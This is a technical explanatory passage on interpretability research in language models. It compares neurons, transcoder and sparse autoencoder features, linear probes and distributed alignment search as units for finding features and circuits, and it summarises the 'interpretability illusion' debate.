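A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues show this by rotating two features 45 degrees off their coordinate axes, which makes both coordinates polysemantic even though the feature directions stay at right angles.

A ReLU layer can't hold exactly this arrangement if both features only raise neurons above zero, because one of the rotated directions needs a negative entry. It can hold a similar one, in which feature 1 raises the two neurons by (1, 0.5) and feature 2 raises them by (0.5, 1). Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features, and subtracting half of the second neuron's value from the first always leaves exactly 0.75 times feature 1. Shi and colleagues would count this as superposition, because their definition requires only overlapping directions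 and recoverable features. Under the usual definition, which requires more features than dimensions, the features are just misaligned with the neurons.

Neurons can also end up sharing features by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that this can happen even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. It works like this:

1. Random starting weights make each feature correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the others.
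2. Training strengthens useful weights in proportion to their size, while a penalty on activations shrinks all of them by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows and the small ones vanish.
3. If two features happen to start with the same favourite neuron, they can both end up on it.

With n features and m neurons, the chance that two given features start with their largest weights (in absolute value) on the same neuron is 1/m. In the toy model, they keep sharing that neuron only if their weights on it have opposite signs, which happens about half the time. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096, and the experimental results were close to this formula.

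The rate may not carry over to real MLP layers. The model's hidden layer had no activation function, so one neuron could be positive for one feature and negative for another, which a ReLU neuron can't do. The training inputs also contained only one feature at a time, so features that shared a neuron never interfered with each other. Real features sometimes occur together, which would favor separating them during training. Lecomte and colleagues also find other causes of the same result, including noise in the neurons' values. Their model is another case in which something other than the architecture singles out the axes, because its hidden layer could rotate freely without the penalty on activations.

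What a researcher should do next depends on why a neuron responds to several features. If there are few features but they don't line up with the neurons, she can look for a better set of axes. If features share neurons by accident, a wider layer should help, because n²/4m falls as the number of neurons, m, grows. If there are more features than neurons, no set of axes has one for each feature, so she needs more directions than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, are designed to find those directions. She can't tell which case she is in from a neuron's responses alone.

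### Polysemantic but better than a random direction

A polysemantic neuron can still be more informative than a random direction, as de Varda and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer has 1,280 neurons, each neuron's activation rises by 10 for either of two unrelated features, and each feature is present in 1% of texts. If one neuron responds to French and to legal contracts, a high activation raises the chance that the text is French from 1% to about 50%.

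If the researcher reads a random direction instead, French text typically shifts the reading by about 0.28, while the other features together give it a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even if French text raises the reading along that direction, a reading two standard deviations above average increases the probability that the text is French from 1% to only about 1.5%. Every neuron in this layer is polysemantic, yet each would still score well above a random direction in a rotation test.

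Because of superposition, a privileged basis does not give each neuron one readable meaning. Neurons can still be more informative than arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues found evidence for this in image classifiers, where rotating a ReLU layer removed most of its concept detectors.

The audit by Huang and colleagues offers related evidence from a language model, although it compares neurons with other neurons and not with random directions. They trained probes to predict from a neuron's value whether a phrase fitted a description. The probes reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.60 when they used the neuron that GPT-4 had described, and 0.29 when they used a random neuron from the same layer. The gap was smaller when the probes could combine 16 neurons, with scores of 0.73 for neurons with similar descriptions and 0.69 for random ones.

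## Circuits traced through neurons

A neuron doesn't need a single meaning to be useful to a researcher. To find out how a model chooses between "is" and "are", she only has to find the neurons that affect the choice, and those neurons can also respond to other things. A privileged basis might therefore help her trace a particular computation even if she can't label every neuron.

### How researchers trace and test a circuit

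A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Its nodes are units such as MLP neurons, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits for subject-verb agreement. In this task, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the researchers subtract its score for "is" as the next word from its score for "are". Each sentence has a partner, here "The parent", that calls for the other verb. The procedure has four steps:

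1. Attribution: estimate each unit's contribution to the model's preference for the right verb. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 for "The parent" and 3 for "The parents", and raising it by 1 raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.
2. Selection: average the attributions over 300 training pairs, and keep the units with the highest averages as the circuit.
3. Ablation: on 40 new pairs, fix every unit outside the circuit at its average value over a data set, and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right verb.
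4. Reverse ablation: fix the units inside the circuit instead, and measure again.

Step 3 gives the circuit's faithfulness and step 4 its completeness. Both use a scale on which the intact model scores 1 and a model with every unit fixed scores 0. Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 4 and the model with every unit fixed prefers it by 0.5. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.94. If the rest of the network gives 0.7 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.06. Despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness near 0, because a high value would mean that the rest of the network can do the task without it.

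### MLP activations give smaller circuits than MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. Each of its MLP blocks computes two linear projections of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the two entry by entry to produce the MLP activations. Like a ReLU, entry-by-entry multiplication depends on the choice of axes, so the activations have a privileged basis, but the MLP outputs don't.

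Circuits in the MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits in the MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues found a similar gap in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They point out that earlier circuit studies had compared learned features with MLP outputs, which those studies treated as neurons. If so, part of the neurons' poor reputation came from tests on MLP outputs, whose coordinates have no special role in the architecture.

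Even so, the neurons at first gave somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's effect over several points between its values for the two partner sentences, which is slow and can be noisy. Their replacement, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants for a given sentence and needs only one backward pass. It also halves the credit wherever the network multiplies two quantities. For example, if the network computes 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 12, for a total of 24, which is twice the output.

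With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits made of autoencoder features were about as small. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and a circuit counts the same neuron at two different words as two nodes, so 200 is a tiny share. But the test fixes only the type of unit under study, so the attention heads keep running. The 200 neurons are enough to control the choice of verb, but they aren't the whole mechanism. The connections between neurons are also complex, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness when they pruned connections as well.

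The autoencoder circuits were small even though the autoencoders took the MLP outputs as input, and those outputs have no privileged basis. The outputs' stored coordinates were a poor choice of units, but other directions in the same space were better.

#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked a chat-tuned version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier found these intermediate steps in one of their own models using transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to approximate an MLP block's output from its input.

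After removing 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit, Arora and colleagues used the neuron method to find 257 neurons with high attributions. They read automatic descriptions of the 257 and picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind.

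The interventions are better evidence than the labels. The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the labeled explanation covers only about 9% of the circuit. Even the chosen neurons match their labels loosely. The description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". In an agreement circuit, one neuron was strongly positive for the English "it" and strongly negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. These neurons carry information that the model uses on the task, but their labels would be poor guides to what they do elsewhere.

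### Is the privileged basis the reason?

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis causes the hundredfold gap. Their appendix shows that a few MLP activations have much larger attributions than the rest, and this skew is stronger than in the other layers they compared, so a small number of units has a large combined effect. The high attributions are also spread across the model's layers, while those for MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two. These statistics don't show what causes the gap.

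The two layers differ in width as well as in privilege. Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations and 4,096 outputs. If the axes were arbitrary, extra width should make circuits larger. Suppose a single neuron carries a layer's whole contribution to the task. After a random rotation, its attribution spreads over every coordinate, and capturing 90% of it takes about 44% of the coordinates, which is about 1,800 of 4,096 or about 6,400 of 14,336. Real layers are messier, because thousands of neurons change at once and some rotated coordinates will help by luck. Still, width alone seems unlikely to explain why the wider layer has smaller circuits.

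Layer width could matter in combination with the nonlinearity. Results from the toy models suggest that a layer with more neurons can give more features a neuron of their own. The gap might then be much smaller in a model whose MLP layers were as narrow as its residual stream, even though the MLP activations would still have a privileged basis.

A rotation test would partly separate these possibilities. A researcher could apply a random rotation to the MLP activations, trace and ablate circuits in the rotated coordinates, and undo the rotation before the block computes its output. This keeps the width fixed, leaves the intact model's output unchanged and requires no training. Arora and colleagues don't report such a test, and nobody seems to have published one for neuron circuits. If the circuits were much larger in the rotated coordinates, that would show that the neuron axes matter. Showing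 that the nonlinearity is the reason would also require comparing against models trained without it, as Godfrey and colleagues did for image classifiers.

The closest evidence comes from the residual stream, where de Varda and colleagues found that classifiers for linguistic properties relied on fewer coordinates in the stored axes than in rotated ones. But they trained those classifiers themselves, so the result doesn't show how the model's own later layers read the stream. The privileged basis is the most plausible explanation for small neuron circuits, but it hasn't been decisively tested.

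### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons are good units for tracing circuits, a method that learns its own units might find some of the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such overlaps in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another, roughly as a neuron does. In these models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron reads along a different direction in each case, so they count each neuron as two units, one per sign.

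They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Chance can't produce many such matches, because the layer they studied most, in Gemma 3 4B, has 20,480 signed neurons in a 2,560-dimensional stream, and a random direction would typically have a cosine below 0.1 with even the closest neuron.

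Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active much more often than other features. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of one transcoder's features and 64% of its activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers, but the share depends on the model and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the share two thirds of the way through each model ranged from 38% to 83% and was above half in most of the transcoders. With a threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half in 7 of the 13.

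#### Which features come back after retraining?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting weights. Retraining a transcoder often produces different features, so a feature that recurs is more likely to reflect something in the model. With about 65,000 features per transcoder, 13,000 recurred, and 9,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features per transcoder, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those were neuron features. The 22,000 total is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons.

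This finding depends on how the transcoder limits the number of active features. The transcoders above keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Another type, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred across runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which may be combinations of neurons that the model really uses. They are a good reason not to conclude that neurons are the only stable structure in the layer.

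Another comparison favours the neuron features. Around a given input, a matrix can approximate how small changes to an MLP block's input change its output. The transcoder's matrix had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, and the remaining features gave about 0.05. This comparison tests only small changes, so it could miss a feature that matters when the model switches from one kind of input to another.

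#### An addition circuit

Feucht and colleagues had earlier traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing their contributions cut accuracy to 30.6%. Of these features, 63 write in directions that closely match those of neurons, and the other 24 match less well.

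Removing the 24 weaker matches alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the other 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing all 87 left it at 30.6%. The 24 therefore seem to contribute when the others are missing, perhaps as a backup.

### Strong activations are coherent, weak ones are not

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to compare how coherent neurons and transcoder features are. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit another excerpt activated. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but its accuracy dropped noticeably more for neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

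This is consistent with the toy models, where some neurons have a primary feature and weaker secondary ones. It is also consistent with Gemma 3 4B, where a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its matched neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. The transcoder seems to keep part of the neuron's activity and leave out the rest.

Transcoders also learn specific features that individual neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they chose the single unit in the first six layers that best separated text containing the pair from text with only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs when the units were transcoder features and for none when they were neurons. Small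 groups of neurons still separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, so the layer contains the information even though no single neuron is dedicated to it.

A larger supply of neurons may help. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and has over 90,000 neurons per layer. In the same test, its neurons matched 20.1% of the pairs. The models differ in too many ways to be sure that the number of neurons explains the difference, but we would expect this result if width determines how many features get their own neuron.

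#### Keeping only the most active neurons

If a neuron's weak activations are the problem, one remedy is to ignore them. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, keeping the ten most active neurons for each token and setting the others to zero. They compared these thresholded neurons with plain neurons, sparse autoencoders and a transcoder on a standard set of tests. One test, similar to OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL, scores automatic descriptions of units by the accuracy of predictions made from them, with 1 being perfect. One of the researchers also judged whether each of 50 units of each type from Gemma 2 2B showed a clear pattern, without knowing the unit's type.

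| Units | Description score, Gemma 2 2B | Description score, Llama 3.1 8B | Units with a clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.81 | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 0.82 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | Not tested | 27 |
| Neurons in an untrained network | 0.68 | 0.66 | Not tested |

Thresholding brought the neurons' scores close to the autoencoders', which supports the idea that a neuron's strongest activations are the interpretable ones. The scores make every method look better than it is, though, because neurons in an untrained network already reach 0.66 to 0.68. By human judgment, most neurons and most autoencoder features showed no clear pattern. The transcoder did better, mainly by finding more features for simple surface patterns such as a particular word.

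Thresholding also discards most of the computation. The ten neurons are clearer units, but they accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The case for learned dictionaries

People who prefer learned dictionaries can accept most of these findings and reply that neurons work well where the model happens to align a feature with a neuron, and that a dictionary is useful for everything else. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the example of a prompt asking Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none represents red cleanly, but transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do.

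Dictionaries also give a better account of a whole layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders are better than neurons at rebuilding an MLP's output and at preserving the model's predictions when they replace the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result. When they added a small trained correction to the thresholded neurons' output, the neurons became better than the transcoders at preserving predictions but remained worse at rebuilding the output. The comparison of predictions isn't entirely even, because they trained the correction partly to preserve predictions, while transcoders usually learn to rebuild the output.

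For a given number of active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also gave more complete circuits than neurons did in the range that researchers normally use, but the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves did not. The advantage therefore depends on the particular transcoder, and a comparison with one weak transcoder is weak evidence about the method in general.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature of the model. A transcoder feature that combines several neurons may be a property that later layers use, or it may be a convenient way to compress the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the word-pair and colour features they found are truly represented in the original model. There is no such doubt about a neuron, which is part of the computation whatever it means, but that doesn't make it a natural unit for describing the computation.

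#### Early layers and other limits

The evidence for neurons is weakest in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent from the first layers and account for more than half of all activations only from around the middle of the model. They are also less common in the early parts of traced circuits, where they make up no more than a third of the nodes for any transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. The two researchers suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would make a transcoder less likely to copy them. The word-pair test, where neurons did worst, also used early layers.

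Their study covers base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and mostly English text. Its readability scores come from automated judges, and Ye and colleagues relied on one annotator. The circuit results come from a few well-defined tasks, most with short prompts. These limits don't imply that neurons would fail elsewhere, but there is little direct evidence on how well the method works for long conversations with a chat model.

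### What "partly sufficient" means

A circuit can explain a model's behaviour on a task even if its neurons are polysemantic, because the task limits which of their meanings vary. For example, a neuron might respond to both French text and legal contracts. If a researcher compares pairs of sentences that differ only in language, and none are from contracts, the neuron gets a high attribution, ablating it changes the model's behaviour, and the label "French" fits every example she sees. But the label is wrong when the neuron responds to a contract in English.

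Likewise, the experiments on the agreement and Dallas circuits support claims about a neuron's role on a set of inputs, such as "this neuron helps the model answer with a capital when the question asks for one", but not the claim that the neuron represents capitals in general.

In MLP activations, a privileged basis is often enough for researchers to find a short list of neurons that control a chosen behaviour without first training a dictionary, but not to infer what the model represents from a neuron's value on an arbitrary input. That inference is more reliable when the neuron is in a later layer and strongly active, and less reliable for rare, specific features such as word pairs. Researchers who want to reuse a neuron's label outside the task should therefore check it on ordinary text, including text that activates the neuron only weakly.

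## Probes and learned rotations where no basis is privileged

In the residual stream, a single coordinate is only slightly more informative than a random direction, so researchers could not interpret the stream if they could look only at coordinates. But they can also learn a direction from labelled examples, and some ways of doing this work equally well whichever axes are used to describe the stream.

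### Training a linear probe

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the stream represents French. She labels a few thousand texts as French or not, runs them through the model, and records one activation vector h per text at some layer. A linear probe has one weight per coordinate, which together form a vector w, and a constant b. It estimates the probability that a text is French as

p = σ(w·h + b)

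where σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p for each French text and −log(1 − p) for each of the others. The model's own weights stay fixed. She then measures how often the probe is right on new texts.

If a colleague rotates the stream, every h becomes Oh. Changing the probe's weights to Ow gives

(Ow)·(Oh) = w·h

because rotations preserve lengths and angles. So every probe on the original stream has a counterpart on the rotated one with the same predictions and the same loss. Many probes also have a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, but that sum is the squared length of w, which rotation doesn't change either. The best probe in network A, where French is on coordinate 7, is therefore exactly as accurate as the best probe in its rotated copy, B.

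Unlike rotating the axes, stretching them can change the result of training a probe with a penalty on the squared length of its weights. If an invertible matrix M changes h to Mh, the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw still give the same predictions, but their squared length can change. Rescaling each coordinate to the same standard deviation before training is common, and it also makes the penalised result depend on the stored axes.

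### Sparse probes depend on the axes

A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and its size depends on the axes. The weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of about 1.41. With 1,280 coordinates, a random rotation typically turns a single weight of 1 into 1,280 small weights whose absolute values add up to about 28.5. The penalty therefore favours properties that line up with a few coordinates, and a probe trained on the rotated stream will usually make different predictions from one trained on the original.

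Limiting the number of coordinates a probe can use has an even clearer effect. Suppose French text adds 10 to coordinate 7, and every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses only coordinate 7 is almost always right. After a random rotation, French text shifts even the best single coordinate by only about 1, so a one-coordinate probe is right on about 69% of a balanced set of texts. A probe that uses all the coordinates is as accurate as it was before the rotation.

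Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used probes limited to k neurons to look for over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed MLP activations because these have a privileged basis, and saw no reason, apart from quirks of optimisation, to expect sparsity in the residual stream. With k = 1, they found a neuron in each of several models that was active almost only on French text. Setting it to zero raised loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, and barely affected loss on other text.

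A property may need several neurons without being in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent "living female soccer player" by combining such neurons. A probe limited to one neuron would do badly at detecting that combination, even though each neuron has a clear meaning.

A sparse probe, which uses only a few coordinates, can fail on the residual stream either because the stream doesn't represent the property or because the property doesn't line up with the stored coordinates. Running a second probe on the same vectors, with access to all the coordinates, would distinguish these cases.

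### Subtracting the class averages

A simpler method needs no training. Subtracting the average activation vector of the other texts from that of the French texts gives the difference-of-means direction. Rotating the stream rotates both averages and hence their difference, so the method doesn't need a privileged basis.

One way Gurnee and colleagues chose neurons for their sparse probes was to rank them by the difference between their average values in the two classes. These differences are the entries of the difference-of-means direction. Using the whole direction doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but keeping only its largest entries does.

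The difference of means and a probe's weights can point in different directions. Suppose French text adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, while something unrelated to French adds the same large random number to both. The difference of means is close to (1, 0). But the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the random number, so its weights point along (1, −1). The probe is better for detecting French, but the difference of means better reflects how French text changes the stream, so it is the more natural direction to edit.

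### Information the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information about French is present, but not that the model uses it. If the researcher tests the probe on its training texts, success may not even show that the information is present. With 1,280 coordinates and at most 1,281 texts, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

A probe that works on new texts can still read something that the model ignores. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 activations, which a matrix reduces to 768 outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. A probe could learn to detect French from those dimensions alone. To find out whether the model uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activations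 along it and see whether the model's output changes.

### Distributed alignment search

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and records part of a layer's activation vector. She then runs the model on another input, the base, but replaces the same part of the vector with the recorded values. If that part represents some variable, the model should behave as if the variable had the value it has in the source.

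Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail when the part consists of coordinates. They built a small linear network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer is the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8, and answers yes if the result is positive.

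| Inputs | Hidden values | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (base) | −0.34 and 0.94 | −1.20 | No |
| 1 and 1 (source) | 0.60 and 1.28 | 0.08 | Yes |

Moving the first hidden value from the source into the base makes the hidden values 0.60 and 0.94 and the result −0.26, so the answer stays no. If that value represented the first input, the answer should have changed to yes. If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are the two inputs, and swapping the first one correctly changes the answer to yes. The first test failed only because it used the hidden layer's original axes, which are arbitrary because the layer has no activation function.

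Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation:

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the model's behaviour and picks one of its variables.
2. She chooses a layer and the number k of dimensions that might hold the variable.
3. For many pairs of inputs, she rotates both activation vectors, replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the model finish.
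4. The algorithm predicts what the output should be if the variable had its value from the source. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the model, to make the outputs match.
5. She scores the rotation by the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output, ideally on new pairs. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions. The method needs no privileged basis, because the rotation it learns can compensate for any rotation of the layer.

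Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on a layer that does have a privileged basis. They trained small ReLU networks to judge whether the first two of four objects match if and only if the last two match. DAS found rotated directions in the first layer for the two comparisons, reaching 100% accuracy in the best setting, where chance is about 50%. A direct search for groups of neurons reached at most 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. These scores come from the pairs used for training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

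### Comparing rotations with the stream's coordinates

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared DAS with other ways of choosing what to swap, mostly in the residual stream. One task used multiple-choice questions about colours. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then looks up its letter. The base and source questions have different answer positions and letters, so swapping in the source's position should make the model give the base question's letter at that position, while swapping in the source's letter should make it give that letter.

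Apart from DAS, the methods were:

- swapping the whole vector;
- learning which of the stored coordinates to swap;
- learning which principal components to swap (principal components are rotated axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them);
- learning which features of a publicly available sparse autoencoder to swap.

These are the percentages of successful swaps in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers:

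| Variable | DAS | Stored coordinates | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: answer position | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Colour questions: answer letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Science questions: answer position | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Addition: whether to carry a one | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
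| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| A city's country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| A city's language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

DAS was best on every variable, beating the stored coordinates by 3 to 11 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions off the axes are generally better units of analysis. DAS's lead isn't surprising, because it is the only method that builds its directions from the proposed algorithm, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for the others.

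The stored coordinates did better than one might expect in a layer without a privileged basis, and they beat the autoencoder features on every variable. Mueller and colleagues describe this as autoencoder features failing to improve on neurons, but they use "neuron" for a coordinate of any vector, including the residual stream. The result doesn't show that single coordinates are meaningful, because the learned selection can include many of them. The benchmark doesn't include randomly rotated coordinates, which would be a useful comparison. Principal components are also rotated axes, and they usually did worse, though Mueller and colleagues suspect that having only about 100 training examples lowered their scores on the colour questions.

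#### More flexible searches

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler of its two versions raised the score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. It didn't help with carrying in addition, where it scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54.

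Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. They call for more controls to show that the variable is in the model rather than learned by the method.

Ordinary DAS has a milder version of this problem. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that did no better than chance on the matching task. In small networks, it couldn't find a rotation that made the swaps work. Accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS had many more random mechanisms to search. Running DAS on an untrained copy of the model would therefore be a useful baseline for a high score in a wide layer.

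### Can a swap work for the wrong reason?

Makelov and colleagues argue that a search can also find a misleading direction in a trained model. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value seems to carry the input. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

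If we now swap along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, with a source input of 5 and a base input of 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if the direction carried the input. But according to Makelov and colleagues, the swap used the variation in the ignored first value to activate the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name (first or second) to the residual stream, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position in the MLP activations of layer 8 and another in the residual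 stream just after that layer. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0% |
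| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned stream direction, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that has no effect by itself, and swapping all the MLP activations didn't help. The stream direction kept nearly all its effect. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

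Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to this problem because all information at a given position has to pass through it. An MLP layer only adds to a stream that already carries the signal, and most of the layer's activation dimensions don't affect its output. So the misleading direction was in the MLP layer, even though that layer has a privileged basis and the residual stream, where the trustworthy direction was, does not.

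#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test of removing the ignored part would also rule out the third hidden value in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real carrier of the input. Adding 2 to the third value and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third coordinate's direction counts as ignored. Without that part, a swap meant to move the output from 1 to 5 moves it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change.

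There is no reason to prefer the third coordinate of the copying network over the suspect direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two. Along the suspect direction, the hidden vector has the value 0.71x and the output weight is 1.41, so this direction contributes x to the output, as the third coordinate does. The hidden layer has no activation function, so neither set of axes is privileged, and which direction counts as the real carrier depends on the axes someone chose when drawing the network.

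This doesn't refute the GPT-2 result, because a similar change of axes there would have to mix the MLP activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the search didn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

Wu and colleagues respond that an intervention that changes only 4% of answers has failed to find any structure in the MLP layer, so there is no finding to explain away. They argue that the fall in preference is misleading because it can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the right name. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned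 one direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may only insert the answer to the other question, and probably won't work for other facts.

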